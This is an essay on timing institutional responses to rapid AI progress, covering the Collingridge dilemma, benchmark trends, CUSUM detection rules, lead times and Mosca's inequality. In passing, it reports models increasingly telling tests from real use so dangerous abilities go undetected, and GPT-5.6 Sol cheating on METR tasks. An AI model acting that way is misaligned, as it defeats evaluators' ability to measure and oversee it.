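# When institutions should respond to fast-advancing AI capability

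## What institutions decide when they time a response to AI

Legislatures, regulators, courts, schools and public agencies must decide both how and when to respond to artificial intelligence (AI). A new rule or hiring programme can come too early and address a problem that never arrives, or come too late, after people have been harmed or work has piled up. Scholars of technology have argued about such timing since at least 1980. AI makes the question more pressing because it improves from month to month, while most institutions plan in years.

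On 4 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, gathered senior officials outside Brussels to prepare a speech on the coming year's priorities. AI dominated the agenda, with one adviser talking about economic gain and others about danger. Afterwards the commissioners kept asking what they could do, and whether tightening regulation to meet AI's new dangers would lose Europe money and influence if other countries did not follow. The New York Times described the meeting in an article that The Indian Express carried as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. By the end of the month the Commission had not reached a conclusion.

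If the European Commission acts this year, it will base its rules on today's AI systems, above all agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. European companies will bear the cost before anyone can measure the benefit. If the Commission waits, it will learn more about what agents do and keep its choices open, a gain economists call option value, but in the meantime businesses will build agents into their routines and become harder to regulate. The Commission knows the risk of basing rules on current systems well, having proposed the EU's AI Act 18 months before ChatGPT came out.

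### Capability, diffusion and the work that follows

Capability is what AI systems can do, and diffusion is the spread of AI into use by people and organisations. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, people have to gain access to a technology and organisations have to fit it into their routines before it spreads through an economy. Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

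More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the panel, but its effects on work differ between countries. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome, though the American figure covers only the youngest workers.

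Most of the extra work AI creates for an institution comes from its spread among users. A tribunal, for example, notices AI when claimants start using it, regardless of the latest test scores. Risk can come sooner, because one very capable system used by a few people may be enough to do damage. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anyone responsible for a bank's computers had reason to worry before the model went on general sale.

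A response is any change that an institution makes because of AI, from hiring one expert to passing a law. Backlog is work that has arrived but that nobody has dealt with. For example, a hypothetical tribunal receives 1,000 appeals against benefit decisions each month and decides 1,000. Claimants then begin to draft their appeals with AI, in minutes instead of days, and the tribunal receives 1,100 a month. If it changes nothing, its backlog grows by 100 appeals a month and reaches 1,200 after a year. The adjustment burden is all the work and spending needed to bring rules, staff, skills and systems into line with the new conditions. For the tribunal, that means salaries and training for new caseworkers, probably a new filing system, and perhaps a change to the appeal rules.

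### Four kinds of response

There are at least four kinds of response to AI, and they need not start at the same time. In public debate, people often treat them as a single step that a government either takes or puts off.

Gathering information includes counting the appeals that claimants wrote with AI, testing models and collecting reports of accidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents. Capacity-building means acquiring the staff, information, legal powers and tools to act later, without yet restricting anyone. For instance, a regulator might borrow engineers from a university for two years. Binding rules restrict people, and someone has to enforce them. Support for people who lose out includes retraining and income support, perhaps for the young workers in the American figures.

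These responses need different amounts of knowledge. The tribunal can count its appeals without any view about the future of AI. Before it hires, it needs some reason to think the extra work will last. Before it changes the rules of appeal, it has to know which appeals are causing the trouble, and if it is wrong, the new rule binds every claimant until someone repeals it. A retraining programme has to know who has lost work, and the American and Danish data show how hard that is to predict from the technology alone.

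Some responses also depend on other responses. A rule does little without people who can enforce it. The EU had this problem when it passed the AI Act before it had the staff to enforce it.

### Why the right moment is hard to find

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say in which direction. By the time the effects are clear, firms, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

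The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, illustrates the Collingridge dilemma with the motor car. A British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906, before they were in wide use, and worried most about the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of carbon dioxide emissions from energy, and governments find its emissions hard to reduce. The commission focused on the wrong harm, so gathering information early doesn't guarantee that an institution will foresee the most serious risks.

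Restricting early also has drawbacks. Chesterman notes that when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, American researchers fell behind their counterparts abroad. Collingridge advised putting less effort into prediction and more into keeping decisions flexible or reversible, so that a society can correct them once the effects show. Chesterman thinks this is promising but not easy, since by the time anyone wants to reverse a decision, it may well be too late.

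The usual statement of the pacing problem comes from the writer Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The problem differs from the Collingridge dilemma, though people sometimes treat them as the same, because either can occur without the other. Cars spread over decades, slowly enough for any parliament to keep up, yet Britain still faced the dilemma. A legislature may also understand a technology well but need three years to pass a law, by which time the technology has changed. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem but not with the Collingridge dilemma, which they could make worse by leading legislatures to act when they know less.

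The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a related difficulty called the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

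Part of that delay is the time research takes. Another part arises because government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing at all. An institution can address at least some of these problems by paying for better tests and demanding more disclosure. The UN panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable.

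### Two ways to be wrong

An institution deciding when to respond to AI can make the mistake of acting on a change caused by transient hype, or of waiting through one caused by a sustained rise in capability. Transient hype is a surge of attention, investment or demand that passes without a lasting change in what AI does. A rise in capability is sustained if it persists and keeps adding to the institution's work or risk.

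The table uses the same invented tribunal, with its 100 extra appeals a month. If one caseworker decides ten appeals a month, ten new caseworkers would handle the increase.

| | The extra appeals keep coming | The extra appeals stop after three months |
|---|---|---|
| **The tribunal hires ten caseworkers now** | Good timing. The backlog stays small and claimants get their decisions on time. | Mistake: acting on a change that fades. The tribunal pays ten salaries for work that no longer arrives. |
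| **The tribunal waits a year** | Mistake: waiting through a change that lasts. The backlog reaches 1,200 appeals, and the tribunal still has to hire. | Good timing. About 300 appeals run late, and the existing staff clear them with overtime. |

If the tribunal waits, it has a backlog of 300 appeals at the end of the third month, whichever column applies. Its own figures don't yet show whether waiting was a good decision.

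A slowdown in AI research also doesn't settle which column applies. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically. But even if progress plateaued completely, today's systems would remain in use, and claimants who have learned to write appeals with AI would presumably keep doing so.

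### Where things stand in late 2026

AI capability is rising quickly. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A better-known measure is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates the length of software tasks, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent fails half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports estimates of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

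In the UN panel's chart, this task length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. If an institution waited a year, systems would manage tasks about 3.5 times as long at the older rate (2 to the power of 12/6.6) and about 6 times as long at the newer one. METR's tasks have since become too easy to show which rate holds, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

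METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (between 1.5 and 2.8 times), mostly because AI was helping with the research, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government that relied on that report in the summer would have planned for slower progress than was actually occurring.

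There is a serious case that benchmarks overstate AI's progress in everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam accepts that the capabilities are impressive but questions how much of the rise carries over to the messy, everyday work that makes up most of what a tribunal or ministry does.

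There is less disagreement about governments, though the evidence is weaker. The Times reporters drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and concluded that the gap between policymaking and technology was one of the widest ever. In the US Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing after Anthropic's April warning. Five months later, neither that bill nor dozens of other AI safety and security proposals had a vote in sight, according to The Indian Express version of the article.

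The article relies on twenty-odd interviews rather than a poll, and people who work on AI policy are more likely than most to find it urgent. It also discusses two kinds of delay together. Trahan's bill stalled amid lobbying and disagreements over details, while India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya took a lighter-touch or wait-and-see approach, which may be a reasonable decision about timing rather than a failure to make one.

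The United Nations panel had reached a similar conclusion in July, that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which come with any measure of their real-world effect. The panel's agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker corroboration than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report for the evidence dilemma. Drawing on other research, the panel also says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in the technology and adapt their rules to it. A ministry without such staff may call its policy wait-and-see, but it has nobody who can judge when to act.

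## Telling a sustained rise in capability from a passing surge of attention

When the tribunal's appeals rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a month, its managers have to judge whether the rise will last, and the first few months of figures aren't enough to tell them. They can also look at AI test scores, how many people use and pay for AI, share prices and the newspapers.

An institution's own caseload is the best evidence if it is worried about workload, because that is the work it will have to do. If it is worried about dangerous abilities, the best evidence is test scores, because a system can be dangerous before many people use it. Use and revenue are weaker evidence in both cases, since they show that AI is spreading but not which institutions it will affect, and share prices and press coverage are the weakest.

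### Test scores

Two public measures of general capability are METR's task length and an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR pays human experts to do most of its tasks and times them, and for the rest it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each length. In January METR (2026) calculated that the length at which agents succeed half the time had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

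METR distrusts its measurements above 16 hours because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's latest public entry, from May, covers Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these results robust. Joel Becker of METR had already said that the team was "increasingly nervous" about its published measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

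Epoch AI's index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Earlier kinds of model had gained 6 points a year. The rise follows a straight line, so it has no doubling time. Epoch's trend line, based on record-setting models up to June 2026, predicted a score of about 166 in mid-September. That month, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 166. The trend line gives 168 for 19 November, with a 90% range from 165 to 174.

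Record scores come at uneven intervals, though, and a gap between them can look like a plateau. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a score of 126, and no model beat it until the end of February 2024. An agency that concluded that winter that AI had stalled could have cited almost a year of data, but the top score then rose by 40 points in about two and a half years. A shorter gap occurred this summer. No model in Epoch's data up to 1 September beat Claude Fable 5's June score, but GPT-6 Astra did a couple of weeks later.

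Test scores can also exaggerate progress. Most tests use problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. How a test is run also affects the score, so officials can form very different ideas of a model depending on which score they read. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard version, which wipes that reasoning after every move.

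Observers can also miss a real rise in capability, because the public sees only released models. In METR's study of Anthropic, scores from unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the underlying pace hadn't changed. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

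### Use and revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than attention, since customers who get nothing from a product tend to stop paying for it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

Part of the apparent acceleration in those figures comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year, the combined rate is about 4.2-fold when Anthropic earns a tenth of the total and about 6.8-fold when it earns half. Revenue can also understate use, because the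 price of AI is falling.

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that it is getting much work done. In an early 2025 experiment by METR (2026), software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). METR believes that AI had begun to speed developers up by early 2026, but its follow-up study is only very weak evidence of how much, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part.

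Users' own estimates of how much AI helps them are an even worse measure. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR gave those estimates very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

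### The institution's own caseload

A monthly count of appeals, complaints or incident reports doesn't depend on benchmarks or sales figures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. An agency that logs and ranks such flaws has to deal with all of them, even if the next model is no better.

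Many things besides AI can change a caseload. The tribunal would also receive more appeals if the government cut a benefit or shortened the deadline for appealing. The tribunal could ask claimants on the appeal form whether they had used AI, and compare the answers month by month. It could also compare benefit appeals with other work that the same events would affect but AI would not.

Caseloads also lag behind capability, since claimants need time to change their habits.

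### Share prices and the press

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, The Next Web). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 24/7 Wall St.). A minister could easily have read these falls as the end of a bubble and shelved an AI hiring plan.

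Capability kept rising while technology stocks fell. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors had been worrying about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. None of those worries is about what the systems can do. A long fall in share prices could eventually slow research by making money scarce, but share prices are weak evidence of what the systems can do this month.

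Share prices aren't fully independent evidence either. Coast FM notes that markets have reacted to small changes in AI assessments, and tweaks to METR's tests might have changed its results. An official who treats a high test score and a jump in share prices as separate evidence may be counting the same evidence twice.

Press coverage swings even faster. In January 2026 Realtid's *AI-forskaren* reported the view of Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University in Sweden, that people had begun to sober up about AI. By September the president of OpenAI was suggesting that GPT-6 Astra might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Wärnestål's point was more careful than the headline. He doubted that language models would lead to general intelligence, but he expected them to become standard in tools for working with text. If he is right about those tools, a tribunal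 that receives written material has reason to respond, whether or not general intelligence arrives.

### A rule for raising the alarm

An institution that counts its cases every month can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. It adds up small excesses that would each look like chance on their own.

The tribunal first works out what is normal. Suppose that before AI it received 1,000 appeals in an average month, with a standard deviation, the usual measure of month-to-month scatter, of 100. Each month it subtracts 1,000 from the count and divides by 100. A month with 1,150 appeals gives x = 1.5. It then updates a running total S:

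S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Each month, the formula adds that month's excess, x, to the previous total, S, subtracts an allowance k, and replaces any negative result with zero. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit h. In normal times x averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling S back towards zero. After a lasting rise of 100 appeals, x averages 1, and with k = 0.5, S climbs by about half a point a month.

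Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k for a CUSUM is half the size of the rise the institution wants to catch. A CUSUM with this k detects such a rise sooner than any other CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms. A false alarm here means concluding that a lasting change has begun when none has.

The table uses invented counts with k = 0.5 and h = 4. In one case appeals rise permanently by about 100 a month, and in the other they jump by 300 for three months and then return to normal.

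| Month | Lasting rise: appeals | S | Short surge: appeals | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 0.3 | 1,300 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1,150 | 1.3 | 1,300 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 3 | 1,020 | 1.0 | 1,300 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1,170 | 2.2 | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1,060 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 1,110 | 2.9 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 1,120 | 3.6 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1,140 | 4.5 (alarm) | 1,000 | 5.0 |

With the lasting rise, the alarm comes in month 8, which is typical. Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* gives an average of about 8 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation at h = 4, and about 10 at h = 5. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the institution's recognition of it.

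A higher limit produces fewer false alarms. Montgomery gives one every 168 readings at h = 4 and one every 465 at h = 5, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter, also gives 465. These figures are for a pair of sums, one to detect rises and one to detect falls. The tribunal watches only for rises, so it gets about half as many false alarms, or one in roughly 336 months (28 years) at h = 4 and one in 930 months at h = 5. A ministry that watches 20 separate counts at h = 4 should expect a false alarm from one of them about every 17 months, and might sensibly choose h = 5.

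If the tribunal starts its chart because it already suspects a rise, it can begin with S at half of h instead of zero. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that at h = 5 this cuts the average detection time from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 readings to 430.

All these averages assume that the normal level is stable and that one month's excess doesn't carry over into the next. Caseloads vary with holidays and seasons, so the tribunal should compare each January with earlier Januaries. Capability has no stable normal level, so applying this rule to Epoch's raw index would trigger an alarm almost at once, even if progress were only following its usual trend. Subtracting the expected 14 points a year first would make the rule respond to departures from that trend.

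### Checking that a rise persists

A three-month surge of 100 appeals adds only 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 to S, well short of the limit. The surge of 300 in the table adds 3 × (3 − 0.5) = 7.5 and sets off the alarm in its second month. The tribunal also cannot wait to see whether S stays high, because S falls by only half a point a month after the surge ends and is still above 4 in month 9, six months later.

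So the tribunal needs a second test that uses the raw counts. It could skip the month after the alarm, in case a surge hasn't ended, and average the appeals over the next three months. If the average is more than 1,050 a month, the tribunal would treat the rise as lasting. In the table, the short surge fails this test because appeals in months 4 to 6 are back at 1,000.

The check takes four months and can still be wrong. With the tribunal's usual variation, a real rise of 100 appeals would pass about four times in five, and three ordinary months would pass about one time in five. Averaging six months instead of three would cut both error rates to about one in nine, but the tribunal would wait seven months after the alarm. An institution that is more worried about a backlog than about a few wasted salaries may prefer to act on the alarm without the check.

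### How far capability moves in the meantime

At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the length of task that AI can manage grows by a factor of about 3.6 in eight months. If the best systems could do three-hour tasks when the tribunal's appeals began to rise, they could do eleven-hour tasks by the time of the alarm. The older doubling time of 196.5 days gives a factor of 2.4. Adding the four-month check extends the delay to a year and raises the factor at the faster rate to about 7.

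Epoch's index rises by a little over 9 points in eight months, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. By the time the tribunal is sure that claimants are using AI, the claimants are probably using a better model than the ones that caused the first extra appeals.

Institutions that check AI capability less than once a month fall further behind. The *International AI Safety Report* was first published in January 2025 as an annual report, but its leaders had to issue an early update before the year ended. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25% in that time.

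### How past judgements turned out

The best-known official verdict that AI was mostly hype is James Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, had asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. Programs that handled toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. After the report, British funding for AI ended at all but a few universities.

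Lighthill was largely right about what the programs of his day could do. The cuts made in response to his report are harder to defend, because they broke up research groups as well as ending weak projects. When the British government launched the Alvey Programme in 1983 to catch up with Japanese computing, the cuts had left it with fewer trained AI researchers to draw on. Lighthill had also assessed the field only once, and nobody had set a condition for reviewing his verdict.

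Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the opposite mistake. In 2016 he predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would disappear. American regulators have since approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans, yet forecasts show the number of radiologists growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) uses this to argue against regulating AI in general, but one failed forecast can't support that conclusion. Hinton more usefully explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his picture of the whole job on one former student who only interpreted scans. The rise in capability was real, and he was roughly right about it, but a medical school that had cut its radiology places on his advice would have responded to a false alarm about jobs.

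More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did worst, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd himself predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

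Todd's explanations for his forecasting errors apply to any institution. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up in 2024 but couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace lasted. He also read low scores too literally. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that fails almost everything may be improving quickly.

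Todd is more bullish than most, and his scoring covers a period when AI happened to accelerate. Forecasters in an earlier survey did better. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. Their only bad miss was on cybersecurity, where they were 20 points too low. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. People have lately predicted AI's slow effects on the economy better than its fast progress on tests, and an institution planning its workload needs to know about both.

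### Whether capability is the right thing to watch

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is a poor guide to AI's effects, because those effects depend on diffusion, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change their habits. They expect large economic effects to take decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. On this view, a tribunal or ministry that relies on test scores will keep preparing for changes that are still many years away.

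Evidence from this autumn gives them a good deal of support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. The models tended to go with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. So two models can score about the same on an index when one is clearly better at a particular employer's work.

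The national figures are consistent with this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that predictions of fast progress in capability were right, and says this makes the lack of disruption even more puzzling.

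For workload, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions should watch adoption. But neither Epoch's test nor Furman's estimate is good evidence that a particular institution can relax. Epoch's standard is the work of a professional researcher, and an appeal letter can fall far short of that and still add to a tribunal's workload. A weak appeal still needs a decision, and may well take longer than a strong one. GDP is too coarse a measure to help, because a 10% rise in benefit appeals would overwhelm the tribunal without moving national output. An agency that waited for AI to show up in productivity figures would detect the change years late.

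Adoption matters much less for risks that a few users can cause. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed in the "Critical" category of its safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Business Standard reports that it discovered two such flaws in the engine of Google's browser during testing. This ability did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting the model.

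Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that access still matters, and OpenAI did limit the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. But restriction by one company may not delay wider access for long. Models that anyone can download trail closed ones by six to seven months on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, according to Barry and Lee. If that gap holds, a security agency that relied on counting attacks, with an eight-month detection delay, would probably be alerted only after similar abilities were free to download. The agency has to track capability directly, including what companies hold back from release, before its own caseload rises.

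## Working out how long a response takes and when it must start

Only a tribunal whose response will take effect quickly can wait a year to confirm that a rise in appeals will last. Lead time, the time between deciding on a response and having it work in practice, is often several years for public institutions.

### The stages of a response

An institution must notice a change and decide how to respond. It then needs legal authority, money, staff and a system for them to run, and finally it must extend the response to everyone it should cover. Lead time begins at the decision, and the American safety-testing bill had not reached that point by September.

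Suppose the tribunal decides to build a filing system that can sort long, AI-written appeals. It might need 6 months to get the money, 5 to hire specialists, 9 to build and test the system, and 4 to move every office onto it, for a total of 24 months. Some stages can overlap. If the tribunal can hire from its current budget while it waits for the rest of the money, it saves 5 months.

Laws can take years to have any effect even after they pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of machines including robots, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it 26 months later, but it generally applies only from 20 January 2027, as Liu notes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026). This gives manufacturers 43 months to prepare. The whole process takes almost six years. The AI Act, which the Commission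 proposed on the same day, will not apply to its last group of high-risk systems until August 2028.

Technical standards can take longer still. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new encryption methods that quantum computers could not break. It published the first three finished standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months later. Engineers then had to add the new methods to the protocols computers use to communicate. In *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the main internet protocols to be ready around 2027.

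A specialist team can be much quicker. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. It had the prime minister's backing and plenty of money from the start, so an ordinary regulator that has to bid for funds would probably take longer.

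More money would have helped the encryption standards less than it would have helped the British team. Cryptographers come to trust a method by trying for years to break it, and hiring more people would not remove the need for those years.

### Observational, institutional and distributive lag

Liu divides the delay in governing robots that run on general AI models into three lags. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where robots are at work and which tasks they have taken over. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

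In Liu's warehouse example, robots take over moving goods while workers still pick and pack them. Everyone keeps their job, so employment statistics don't reflect the change, even though the work and the hours may have changed a good deal. A rise in appeals is easier for the tribunal to notice because it receives each one directly.

Liu considers institutional lag over only when the institution changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates funded support or delivers material help. A public statement or a preliminary consultation doesn't count. Liu also wants officials to measure coverage, because a regulator can respond quickly to every robot it knows about and still be unaware of most robots.

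The test is useful against governments that count speeches as action, but it doesn't replace an estimate of lead time. By Liu's definition, a regulator ends its institutional lag when it opens a formal review, though it may still be years from changing anything. Liu also gives no measured length for any of the lags and says there is little data on general-purpose robots in use.

The lags can overlap. If AI caused the fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to it, the distributive lag has already begun for them, even while economists argue about the cause.

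### The latest start date

The latest start date is the last date on which an institution can begin a response and still have it ready when needed:

latest start date = date the response is needed − lead time

Suppose the tribunal expects to need its new filing system in 36 months but could need it in 18. With a lead time of 24 months, it has 36 − 24 = 12 months left to start on the central estimate. On the early estimate it has 18 − 24 = −6 months, so it should have started six months ago.

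The alarm and the persistence check in the previous section together take about a year, which would use up all 12 months of slack on the central estimate. The lead time is also a guess. If the project overruns by six months, the latest start date on the central estimate moves from month 12 to month 6.

If the central estimate is a median, the need has an even chance of coming sooner, so an institution that waits until its latest start date will be late about half the time. The length of the delay also matters. If the need comes in month 18, the tribunal will go six months without the system if it starts now, but 18 months if it waits until month 12 and finishes in month 36.

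Planning on the early date also has drawbacks. If the need comes in month 36, the tribunal will have paid to run an idle system for a year. It will also have designed the system for today's appeals, and claimants may be using very different AI by then.

So the choice of estimate depends on how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. The tribunal can still decide appeals late, though some claimants may go without money they are owed in the meantime. It might reasonably plan on the central date and watch for signs that the date is wrong. A security agency can't undo the theft of a secret. When harm is severe and irreversible, planning on the early date is safer, unless that date is so unlikely that the money would do more good elsewhere.

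### Mosca's inequality

Most secure communication on the internet relies on public-key cryptography. This uses mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once somebody does, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that researchers believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently either.

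The mathematician Michele Mosca, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether an organisation is moving fast enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until the old encryption fails. The organisation is late if

x + y > z

If x = 5, y = 4 and z = 10, then x + y = 9 and the organisation has one year of slack. If new findings cut z to 6, the organisation is three years late, even though its own data and computers haven't changed.

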